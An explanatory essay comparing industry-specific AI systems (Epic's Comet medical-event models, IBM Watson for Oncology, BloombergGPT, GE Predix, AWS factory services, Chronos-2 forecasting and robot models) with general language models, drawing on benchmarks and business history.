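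The specialist models did best on every hyperlipidemia task, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why. On one of those tasks, predicting heart attacks within a year, the best specialist scored 0.855 and Comet-L scored 0.809. Comet-L's weakness may have more to do with heart attacks and strokes than with hyperlipidemia, because it never beat the best specialist at predicting either in any group of patients. At best, it tied on heart attacks within a year among patients with high blood pressure.

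Simulation also has trouble with rare events. For first diagnoses, Comet simulated 60 futures per patient, so the smallest nonzero risk it could report was one in 60, or 1.7%. All six diseases were rarer than that in the general population. Comet probably gave many patients a risk of exactly zero and could not rank them against one another, which lowers the AUROC. Comet-L was ahead for all six diseases on another measure, which depends more on how many of the highest-ranked patients go on to develop the disease.

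The test patients were a random tenth of the dataset, from the same years as the rest, so the results don't show how well Comet would work after a new drug arrived or doctors changed how they record a disease. The researchers leave a test on later years to future work. Epic's record is another reason for caution, because Patel and colleagues found that three of its earlier tools, including the first sepsis score, did worse in outside studies than Epic had reported.

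None of the 78 tasks involved predicting sepsis, so these results don't show whether Comet would improve on the first two generations. In its present form, Comet probably could not replace the sepsis score, because its input leaves out blood pressure, temperature and other vital signs. The input also records only the day of a diagnosis, which is too imprecise for a warning needed within hours.

### What Comet took from language models

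Comet uses the architecture of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epic's researchers started from random weights, so Comet did not begin with anything Qwen2 had learned from text. They also took their training objective from language models, and chose the model's size using a method from Google DeepMind's research on language models.

That method involves training many small models with fixed amounts of computing and finding the best size for each. For medical events, the best number of parameters rose in proportion to computing to the power 0.520, and the best number of training tokens to the power 0.512. With 100 times as much computing, both should grow about elevenfold. The exponents for text are almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.51. But the medical models needed about 1,000 tokens per parameter, far more than language models of the same kind.

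Training Comet-L took about 1.4 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, roughly 1,400 times as many. Comet-L's total is about a seventh of the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, and the model would not qualify anyway because it generates medical events instead of language or images.

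Epic could not close this gap just by buying more chips. If the formula still held at GPT-4's scale, the best medical model would need about 41 times as many training tokens as Comet-L, or about 70 trillion, but the whole dataset has only 151 billion. Comet-L's training had already gone through its records about 12 times. Epic could add doctors' notes and images, but the supply of patients is more limited than the supply of internet text was when laboratories first built general models.

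Other researchers had applied language-model designs to medical records before Epic did. Waxler and colleagues mention BEHRT, which adapted Google's language model BERT to the histories of 1.6 million patients, and Med-BERT, which used 28 million. A later model, ETHOS, predicted patients' futures by generating events before Comet did, and Comet borrowed parts of its token system. Epic's main advantage was the amount of data it had. The payment companies also combined a borrowed design with an enormous private record of their customers.

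Epic's older business mattered a great deal to Comet because hospitals had spent years entering records into Epic's software, and Epic had already persuaded hundreds of health systems to pool them. But Comet did not develop from the sepsis scores. There is no sign that it used their formulas, and the project used boosted trees, the method behind version 2 of the sepsis score, mainly as a baseline for comparison.

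Epic's predictions also seem to have done little to advance general models, which would have arrived at the same time without them. GPT-4 was more than two years old when Comet appeared, and Comet's main ideas came from language research. The medical scaling results may interest researchers modelling other kinds of data, but they largely confirm what was already known from text. Cosmos is not a shared resource for AI laboratories either, because Epic restricts the data and the products built on them to health systems that contribute records.

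### From Comet to Curiosity

When Epic launched Comet, it said researchers at health systems in Cosmos could try the model in a virtual laboratory from February 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight*. That month, Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) presented the Curiosity family of models, which also learn from Cosmos to predict the next medical event. Curiosity appears to be either Comet's successor or a new name for it. Seth Hain and Rahul Shah, who have both spoken about Curiosity for Epic, also helped write the Comet paper. Shah emphasises that the model contains no identifiable personal information, according to a March post by Epic (2026).

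Hospitals can't yet use Curiosity as a normal part of their records software. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that 20 organizations were checking its predictions and that Epic planned to build it into the software in March 2027. In an early test, Yale School of Medicine researchers studied 3,000 patients sent home from an emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain. Curiosity was better than a conventional machine-learning model at predicting which patients would come back and need a hospital bed. It also more accurately predicted the whole sequence of care that followed. The study had not been peer-reviewed, and since Yale staff helped write the Comet paper, it may not be fully independent.

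Waxler's team did not compare Comet with a general language model, which would be the most informative test of whether hospitals need a specialised one. A hospital could give a general model a patient's history as text, including the doctor's notes, which Comet can't read, and ask for the risk of readmission. But Comet learned from what happened to more than 100 million patients, most of which no public text describes, and it is cheaper to run. Eighty futures of 2,000 tokens each come to 160,000 tokens per patient, which is affordable with a billion parameters but could be very expensive with a model hundreds of times larger.

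Epic already offers generative AI for other work. Its assistant, Art, summarises records and drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and more than 300 organizations use the summaries. The simpler explanation for this uptake is that Art comes inside the records software hospitals already use, not that experience with risk scores prepared them for newer AI. A hospital could switch Art on whether or not its sepsis score had worked.

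## Watson for Oncology and BloombergGPT, two language systems built for one industry

Epic's risk models use coded medical records, but IBM and Bloomberg each built a single-industry system that worked with ordinary language. From about 2015, IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model for finance. General models get much of their breadth from language, so if any single-industry product was a step toward general AI, it should be one of these two.

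### How Watson answered a quiz question

IBM first built Watson to play Jeopardy!, an American television quiz with questions on almost any subject. According to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, Watson beat two human champions in January 2011, after almost four years of work.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains the method with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The program first worked out what kind of answer the clue needed. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and took several hundred possible answers from the results. A quick check cut these to about 100. The program then added each remaining answer to the clue and searched again. With "Nixon" added, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

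More than 50 scoring programs then weighed the evidence in different ways. One counted the words shared by the clue and the sentence, which gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another compared grammatical structure and favoured Nixon, because the answer had to be the person who received the pardon. Others checked dates and places. For a clue about a tax collector in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. A final model, trained on old questions with known answers, combined all the scores into one confidence estimate. Watson pressed the buzzer only when that estimate was high enough.

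Watson's design was less narrow than Deep Blue's. In 2010 IBM's team tried Watson on a standard research test of question answering. It got 51% right without any changes, and 67% after the team adapted it to the new questions. Watson could therefore handle another set of factual questions with some engineering, but it still only picked answers out of text.

### What IBM sold to hospitals

The cancer product worked quite differently. The health news site STAT investigated it in 2017, in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient. At one Florida hospital, a nurse typed in each patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The software listed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, along with relevant journal articles.

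The recommendations came not from those articles but from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who had taught the system which treatments they preferred for which patients. STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors and five IBM engineers train it on bladder cancer. For some patients, the doctors had to choose a colour without any trial to guide them. The training did not use data on whether patients who received a treatment lived longer.

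Watson for Oncology was thus closer to the expert systems of the 1980s than to the quiz program, and like XCON, it was hard to keep up to date. The hospital's lead trainer said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation, and that the system couldn't change that quickly. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer.

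IBM used machine learning for Watson for Oncology, but trained it on very few examples. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes internal slides from 2017 that list 635 training cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. Four stages of disease and five yes-or-no facts about a patient make 128 combinations, which is more than the number of ovarian cancer cases. The cases were also invented, and one or two doctors per cancer supplied the treatment recommendations.

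Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases in a statement quoted in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). The hospital said that records of past patients don't necessarily reflect the newest standards of care, and that invented cases could include a wider range of treatments. Historical data does have that problem, but a system that learns from invented patients can only reproduce what the people who invented them already believe, so Watson had no way to discover a better treatment.

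### The MD Anderson project

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began a separate project to build its own adviser with Watson. The hospital spent $62.1 million on it and bypassed its university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017), which reports an audit's findings. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* (2017) adds that the hospital never put the adviser into use and that the adviser didn't work with the hospital's latest records software.

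IBM replied, correctly, that the audit concerned procurement and did not assess the technology. In BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector*, IBM claims that the adviser was almost 90% accurate, but it gave this figure without a published study to support it.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that her team spent countless hours getting Watson to read medical records, with their abbreviations, mistakes and different styles of writing. But she called the shortage of patients a showstopper. A hospital might have 10,000 people with lung cancer, but each group becomes small once doctors divide them by type of tumour, previous treatment and side effects. Epic later overcame that shortage for Comet through its records business, not through a better way of reading language.

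### What agreement with doctors could show

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the doctors' choice. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* examines how the system affected novice and expert oncologists, and collects results from several countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covers 250 patients in Shanghai. The table combines results from both papers.

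| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Lung | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Colon and rectum | 81% for colon, 93% for rectum | 89% | 91% |
| Stomach | – | 78% | – |

Doctors often disagreed with Watson for local reasons. In Thailand, they followed regional guidelines, and in China the main reason was cost. In an unpublished Danish study, agreement was only about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

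The figures also depend on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Among the 1,738 patients with a full breakdown, doctors chose a treatment Watson recommended for 55%, one of its alternatives for 29%, one it advised against for 10%, and one it didn't list for 6%. Most studies counted both recommended treatments and alternatives as agreement, which raises the rate from 55% to 84%.

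Agreement also varied widely by cancer type and stage, which the averages don't show. In the pooled data, it was 89% for breast cancer and 58% for stomach cancer. For lung cancer, it was 63% in the earlier stages and 91% in the most advanced.

Even perfect agreement with doctors would have shown only that Watson could repeat what they already did. When Watson and the doctors disagreed, these studies could not show who was right. MYCIN's developers had set a higher standard with their blind test in 1979. IBM wrote on one of its slides that it had designed its concordance studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

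### Unsafe recommendations and the sale of the data

The same slides mention "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of a system test and that no real patient received the advice. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, states that the errors harmed nobody. STAT had reported only that the documents did not mention any harm.

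IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology and that it had released 11 updates in a year. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The sale included a large database of insurance claims and software for medical images. IBM had bought much of this business from other companies in the 2010s, so the sale is weak evidence of the value of Watson's quiz-show technology.

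### Whether Watson's techniques reached general models

Some of Watson's methods resemble those of current AI assistants. An assistant may search for documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers also have models produce several answers to a hard question and then select the best. But Ferrucci and colleagues drew on decades of research into question answering, much of it government-funded, and language-model researchers could use that work without relying on IBM.

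The term "mixture of experts" also appears to link Watson to general models such as DeepSeek's V3. In V3, only some parts of the network process each token. Watson's final ranking used a related idea to combine several models. Ferrucci and colleagues cite a 1991 paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton for this idea, so the two methods have a common origin.

The field took the opposite approach to Watson's on the most important question of design. In a general model, one network learns from text most of the skills that Watson divided among specialised components. Watson's developers had expected their lasting contribution to be a framework to which engineers could keep adding such components. Mitchell was therefore right to list Watson among the systems that people mistook for a first step. General models would very likely have arrived at the same time without the quiz system, and almost certainly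 without the cancer product.

### How Bloomberg built its model

BloombergGPT had far more in common with general models because Bloomberg copied their design. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a transformer with 50.6 billion parameters. They based it on BLOOM, an open language model, reused some of that project's code and chose their model's size with a formula from Google DeepMind.

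The training data contained 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, including Wikipedia, books and computer code. Wu's team wanted a model that would excel at finance without losing ordinary language skills. Financial language has its own meanings. A headline about a company cutting 10,000 jobs sounds like bad news, but investors may welcome it.

Much of the financial text was not exclusive to Bloomberg. Web pages made up 42% of the whole collection, and company filings, most of them from a public US database, made up 2%. News and other documents written by Bloomberg made up 0.7%.

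Training BloombergGPT used 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 chip-hours. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial language models, puts the cost at $2.67 million. The training took 2.36 × 10^23 operations, about 17 times as many as Epic's Comet-L. That is also more than twice the threshold in the European Commission's rule of thumb, so BloombergGPT would count as a general-purpose model even though it was built for one industry. GPT-4 took about 85 times as many operations as BloombergGPT, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

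Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tests and a very close second on the fifth. On Bloomberg's private tests of whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country, it averaged 62, against 36 for the best rival. It was also usually better at turning company names into stock-market symbols, such as Intel into INTC.

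These results show that training on financial text helps when models are otherwise similar. But none of the three comparison models was among the strongest general models of the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier the same month, March 2023.

### GPT-4 on the same tests

Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan ran GPT-4 on the public tests. Their paper, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023), also reports scores for smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task. In the table, the last row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give F1 scores, which fall when a model misses right answers or adds wrong ones. A perfect score is 100.

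| Task | Best of the three open models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether financial news is good or bad | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judge the tone towards a particular subject | 53 | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sort headlines about gold prices | 79 | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Find names in financial contracts | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answer a series of questions about company accounts | 36 | 43 | 76 | 61 |

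GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, though it wasn't built for finance. It led by 35 points on judging whether news is good or bad, and by 33 points on the questions about accounts, which require several steps of arithmetic. Human experts scored 89 on the accounts questions, higher than GPT-4.

The comparison is imperfect. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and the two teams may have tested on different samples of the same data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, which could have included some of the public test questions. Nobody outside Bloomberg could run GPT-4 on the private tests, where BloombergGPT's advantage over its rivals had been greatest. But these problems are too small to explain the 33-point gap on the accounts questions.

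GPT-4 did worst at extracting exact pieces of information. It trailed BloombergGPT at finding names. In a separate test of identifying relationships, such as the one between a company and its director, it scored 47, while a small specialised model scored 56. Part of the difficulty is that the right answer depends on convention. Wu and colleagues ask, for example, whether a program should mark "Mr. Musk" or only "Musk", and the user has to tell a general model which rule to follow.

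The small models' accuracy depended heavily on their training data. The best name-finder in the table was an older statistical method trained on financial contracts similar to those in the test. When it was trained on a general collection of text instead, its score on the same test contracts fell from 83 to 17.

BloombergGPT does not seem to have contributed much to general models. Bloomberg kept the model and its data private but published detailed notes on the training run, including how the team responded when progress stalled. These notes may have helped other developers, but GPT-4 already existed, so general models did not depend on them.

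### Three ways to specialise a language model

There are several ways to make a specialised model, so BloombergGPT's defeat is weaker evidence against such models than people often suggest. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, starting with random parameters. This method gives a company full control over the training text, but the company must pay to teach the model ordinary English as well as finance.

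A cheaper method is further training, in which a developer continues training a finished general model on text or examples from one field. The model keeps most of what it learned earlier. Google made its medical models this way.

A company can also supply documents and tools with each question instead of changing the model's parameters. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a borrower's debt has changed, and the borrower published its accounts this morning. BloombergGPT's financial text ended in July 2022, so its training data would not contain the answer. A general model can read the new accounts as part of the prompt and use a calculator for the sums. *FinGPT* points out that financial models go out of date quickly and that retraining is expensive. At $2.67 million a time, retraining BloombergGPT every month would cost about $32 million a year.

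These methods can be combined. Only training from scratch could have given an industry a separate route to a general model, because the other two methods require an existing general model.

### The contest since 2023

General models were soon competing with versions adapted for medicine. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, answered 90.2% of questions correctly on a test modelled on US medical licensing exams. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, had scored 86.5%. The following year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins found that most of the medical models they tested were no better than the general models they were built from.

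Further training has been more successful with small models. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, a medical version of its open Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. The extra training raised its score on the licensing questions from about 75% to 88%. By Google's account, that was within three points of DeepSeek's much larger R1, at about a tenth of the running cost. However, exam questions are a poor test of the ability to treat patients, and Google was testing its own product.

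In finance, suppliers have moved towards giving models access to documents and tools. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for financial firms that connects to data from companies such as FactSet and S&P Global. The same year, the testing company Vals AI gave general models a search engine and access to company filings, then asked them questions a junior analyst might get. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly.

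Models have improved a lot since then, but the spreadsheet test that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that accuracy is still a problem. The two tests are too different to measure progress. Neither included a model built for finance, so they don't show whether one would do better.

### The case for specialised models

Cost is the best argument for a specialised model when a company repeats one simple task millions of times. The small model that scored 95 on gold headlines was a version of BERT. Even the larger standard BERT has only about 340 million parameters, so it needs less than a hundredth of BloombergGPT's arithmetic for each token. It is also faster, which matters to a trading firm that wants to react to a headline before its competitors.

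Privacy is a good reason for a hospital to run a model on its own computers, so that patients' records never leave the building. This favours specialised models less than it used to, because hospitals can now also download capable general models, although the largest need expensive hardware.

A stronger argument for industry-specific models is that they can train on data general models haven't seen. Wu and colleagues found that BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting new text was greatest for company filings, which were public but usually in PDF files that other developers had left out of their training data. A bank's internal records are even less accessible to other developers. Retrieval can give a general model the few documents relevant to a question, but it can't fit the histories of ten million customers into a prompt. To learn what usually happens to such customers, some model has to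 train on their records, as Comet did with patients' records. That model need not be a language model, and a general model can use its prediction as one input among others.

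## Factory maintenance and inspection, and how firms move from one kind of AI to another

Factories generate enormous amounts of data, mostly sensor readings and photographs rather than the language that Watson and BloombergGPT worked with. Manufacturers use these data mainly to predict breakdowns and find faulty products. Manufacturing also provides the best large-scale evidence on how adopting one technology is linked to adopting another, because the US Census Bureau has asked tens of thousands of plants which digital technologies they use alongside AI.

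### Predicting when a pump will fail

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when its data suggest that it will soon fail, instead of on fixed dates or after a breakdown. Take a pump whose shaft turns on ball bearings. If a small pit forms in a bearing's track, the pump knocks each time a ball rolls over it. A sensor on the casing measures the vibration thousands of times a second, and software reduces each burst of readings to a few numbers, called features. Here are two invented bursts:

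| Bearing | Readings | Overall strength | Peak divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pitted | 1, −1, 1, −1, 5, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The software calculates the overall strength by squaring the readings, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The last column is high when a few sharp knocks stand out from the rest. The frequency of the knocks helps to identify the fault. If the shaft turns 25 times a second and four balls pass the pit on each turn, the pit causes extra vibration at 100 cycles a second, whereas an unbalanced shaft would cause it at 25.

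The next step is to estimate the pump's remaining useful life. Suppose its vibration strength was 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9 at four weekly checks, and similar pumps have failed at about 5.0. If it keeps rising by 0.3 a week, the pump has (5.0 − 2.9) / 0.3 = 7 weeks left. Damage often speeds up, so this estimate is probably too optimistic.

A machine-learning model can learn the pattern from past failures instead. El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues did this for two types of device in *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026), using sensor data and repair logs from Nokia. They labelled each past moment with the number of days until the next failure in the log, capped at 1,000. One of their simpler models used boosted trees on features such as the average, the latest value and the slope.

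The plant then has to decide when to stop the pump. If a planned stop costs 4,000 and a breakdown costs 50,000, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a breakdown before the next scheduled shutdown exceeds 4,000 / 50,000, or 8%. At exactly 8%, the plant would break even even though about eleven of every twelve stops would be unnecessary. Staff who keep opening healthy pumps may stop trusting the alarms, however.

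Most plants have few failures to learn from, partly because they replace parts early. Engineers therefore often train a model only on normal operation and have it flag anything unusual. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of the normal training examples exceeded. With hourly checks, that would mean about 1.2 false alarms a day for each machine, or 240 a day in a plant with 200 pumps. A real plant would need a higher threshold, or to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

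Visual inspection uses cameras to find faults such as scratches, dents and missing screws, often with a convolutional network like the one in the check readers. A model trained on one production line often fails on the next because it has learned the lighting, camera angle and surface finish along with the faults. A model trained on dull grey brackets may mistake reflections on shiny ones for scratches. If the camera on the new line is twice as far away, a scratch will be half as many pixels wide and the model may miss it. Engineers then have to collect new photographs and retrain the model, which is worth the cost on a line that makes a million brackets but perhaps not on one that makes a thousand.

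### GE's platform for all industry

General Electric (GE) made jet engines, power turbines and medical scanners, so it already had machines in thousands of workplaces. In 2013 it launched Predix, a cloud platform for collecting data from industrial machines and running analytics on them. The New York Times' *G.E., the 124-Year-Old Software Start-Up* (2016) describes the plan as a factory equivalent of Microsoft Windows or Google's Android. GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, said the company would be a "top 10 software company" by 2020. According to GE, he also told investors, "We're the only company that will have the machines, analytics and operating systems".

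*Ready For Prime Time* (Kellner, 2016) reports that GE opened Predix to all users in February 2016, after spending $1 billion on it. That December, GE's *How Predix is driving the Industrial Internet of Things* (2016) quoted the company's head of data analytics as saying that Predix had been "more in PowerPoint than reality" four years earlier. By December 2016, 1,400 people worked at GE's software centre in California. Thomas Siebel, who ran the industrial software company C3 IoT, told the New York Times that GE was throwing thousands of people and billions of dollars at the problem but that "they're not software people". Siebel's company sold a competing kind of product, but his doubts proved justified.

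Estimates of the total cost differ. Bold Business gives $4 billion over six years for GE's whole digital programme. Harvard's *Predix at GE*, a course submission, gives about $4 billion for development in 2016 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the $1 billion GE had reported that February. An encyclopedia article, *Predix (software)*, puts the total above $7 billion, including consultants and training.

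A programmer who writes for Windows can expect the same commands to work on every computer, but two plants with identical pumps may record very different data. One might save the pressure every second under the name P101, while the other saves a ten-minute average under "feed pump 3" and keeps its repair records on paper. Someone who knows each plant has to match up the names, fill the gaps and find out which stops were breakdowns. A shared platform can store the results of this work but can't do it. GE had a better chance with its own turbines, because it knew their design and could compare many of the same model.

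GE also caused some of its own problems. In 2017 it paused development for two months to fix faults in Predix, and it later cut its 2020 digital revenue target from $15 billion to $12 billion. GE Digital was responsible for its own profits while still building an expensive product. Forrester's *GE Digital Update* argues that an industrial company can't run a software business the way it runs a product business.

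GE's retreat began after Immelt left in 2017. Guidehouse Insights reports that GE decided to focus on its existing customers, although Predix orders had risen 150% that year and GE expected revenue to double to $1 billion in 2018. Predix had paying customers, but it didn't become the common system for industry. *GE Hits a Reset on Predix*, on Arun Shekhawat's site, reports that Lawrence Culp, who became chief executive in 2018, announced a separate industrial software company owned by GE, with expected business of $1.2 billion.

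GE finished splitting into three companies in 2024. *Predix (software)* presents the platform's failure as a main cause of the break-up. That seems exaggerated, since GE wrote off about $22 billion on its power business in 2018 alone.

### Cloud services after Predix

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tried selling a separate tool for each job. When it launched Lookout for Equipment in 2021, AWS claimed to offer the broadest range of industrial machine-learning services. It has since closed most of the products it named at the time.

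| Service | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout for Vision | Finding visible faults in products | Closed October 31, 2025 |
| Panorama | Adding machine vision to a site's own cameras | Support due to end May 31, 2026 |
| Lookout for Equipment | Spotting abnormal machine behaviour | Support due to end October 7, 2026 |
| Monitron | Predictive maintenance with AWS's own sensors | Closed to new customers |

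The dates come from AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*, CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services* and AWS's *Amazon Lookout for Equipment*. InfoQ (2025) describes AWS's wider cuts, which covered more than 20 services and features, as a way to remove products with low adoption.

AWS had promised that customers could use Lookout for Equipment without machine-learning experience, but they still had to know which sensors mattered and which past stops were failures. A plant whose engineers can prepare such data may prefer to build its own model, while other plants need a supplier to do the work. This may explain the low adoption, and it fits AWS's advice to Panorama customers to use a partner's product or build their own with AWS's general machine-learning tools. Manufacturers can also buy from specialists and from equipment makers such as Siemens, which bought the predictive-maintenance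 company Senseye in 2022.

Predix and the AWS services had no visible influence on general models, which would have arrived at the same time without them. Newer factory models, however, could merge with general AI through either forecasting or robots.

### Forecasting models trained on many series

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as a pump's temperature every hour. Forecasters have traditionally fitted a separate model to each dataset. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are foundation models trained on many series, and they can forecast a new one without refitting.

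Chronos-2, the newest Chronos model, is a transformer with 120 million parameters. It cuts each series into patches of 16 measurements and turns each patch into a list of numbers. One kind of attention then compares patches from different times in the same series. Another compares related series at the same time, so a forecast of the pump's temperature can use its vibration and flow. The model outputs a range of possible values. It might forecast a median of 60°C for tomorrow, with a 10% chance of more than 66°C.

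*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chronos-2 model with other methods on 100 forecasting tasks. The baseline repeated the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday.

| Method | Fitted to each task? | Average reduction in error from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | No | 35.5% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | No | 30.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | Yes | 23.7% |
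| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Yes | 20.5% |
| Combination of statistical methods | Yes | 15.7% |

Chronos-2's average error was about 65% of the baseline's, and CatBoost's was about 76%. The statistical combination failed to finish 11 of the tasks and received the baseline's score on those, so its result somewhat understates its accuracy.

Chronos-2's lead over other foundation models is less secure. Most of the researchers work at Amazon. On a second benchmark, GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 reduced the error by 30.2% and TimesFM-2.5 by 29.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) found that a plain transformer did about as well as either model on that benchmark. *Chronos-2* (2025), the team's earlier report, acknowledges that the model's training data partly overlapped with the training portions of some GIFT-Eval datasets, though not with the test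 portions.

Models trained for a specific task still do better in some specialised fields. In predicting river flow at 1,582 places in Germany, a combination of neural networks trained for that task had a median score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for Chronos-2. After Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on the same German data, it did about as well as the combination.

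### Results on machines

None of these benchmarks is mainly about machine failures, and the two studies closer to factory maintenance reached different conclusions. Wen and Chen tested whether models could recognise when any of 100 simulated jet engines was within 30 cycles of failure. A small neural network fitted to normal engine data had an AUROC of 0.957, while MOMENT-small, a foundation model used without further training, had 0.731. On recordings of pumps in a noisy factory, a conventional method scored 0.694 and MOMENT-small scored 0.550, not much better than guessing.

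The fitted network was also smaller and faster, taking up about 14 kilobytes compared with 138 megabytes for MOMENT-small, and processing a single example in 0.3 milliseconds instead of 13. A foundation model did best in only one of the three settings, forecasting electricity use in buildings, where TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest error.

El-Ghoussani and colleagues got much better results on the Nokia data by combining a foundation model with local training. They left the foundation model, Chronos-2, unchanged and trained a small network to turn its internal numbers into an estimate of a device's remaining life. The average error was 44 days on the first device, against 88 for the best model trained from scratch, and 64 days against 95 on the second.

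The improvement was smaller on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. By that measure, the typical error on the first device fell from about 98 days to 81, a drop of 18%, compared with 50% on the other measure. Large errors matter in maintenance because an estimate that is wrong by six months can lead a plant to miss a failure.

These studies are compatible because they used different foundation models in different ways. Wen and Chen did no further training, while El-Ghoussani's team used nearly 300,000 labelled examples from the first device. A foundation model can apparently reduce how much a plant has to learn from its own machines, but the plant still needs its repair records.

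### Where the training data came from

Factory records played little part in making Chronos-2. Its 23 real training datasets cover subjects such as electricity use, weather, taxi journeys, visits to Wikipedia pages and the workload of cloud computers, and none is labelled as readings from factory machines. Much of the rest of the training data was synthetic, made by a program that generated random trends and cycles and linked them so that a change in one series would affect another, sometimes after a delay.

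Ansari and colleagues also trained versions on real data alone and on synthetic data alone. After the first stage of training, the version trained on the usual mixture of the two reduced errors by 35.2% on the 100 tasks, compared with 32.9% for synthetic data alone and 28.9% for real data alone. Real data did worse partly because the real datasets contained no linked series. Still, a company could build a strong forecasting model without any factory's records, much as TabPFN's developers did for tables.

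The methods here were also imported, in this case from language research. Chronos-2 closely follows the design of T5, a language model from Google. Researchers have also tried to combine language and time-series models. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a single model trained on both text and time series, with about 8% of the computing used for the time series. On GIFT-Eval, the first version's error was only 2% below the baseline, while Chronos-2's was 30% below. After further training to connect text with time series, the model's error rose to 5% above the baseline.

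A general model could instead use a forecasting program as a tool. For example, a maintenance assistant could use Chronos-2 to forecast a pump's temperature, then consult the manual and write the work order. Factory analytics would then be useful to a general model without having helped to create it.

### General robot models

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, such as the same weld on every car door. General robot models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bracket in the blue bin", and generate the movements from them.

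Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows how a robot controller can be built from a language model. Its developers started with models already trained on images and text from the web. They divided each direction of movement into 256 steps and represented each step as a token. If a gripper could move up to 10 cm left or right, one step would be about 0.8 mm. They then trained the model on recordings of people controlling robots, so it learned to produce movements the same way it produces words. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier model without the web training.

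The recordings came from laboratories rather than production lines. Google had collected them with 13 robots over 17 months, mostly in office kitchens. Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset from the same year, combined more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot, largely from research groups. In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which covered tasks such as folding laundry.

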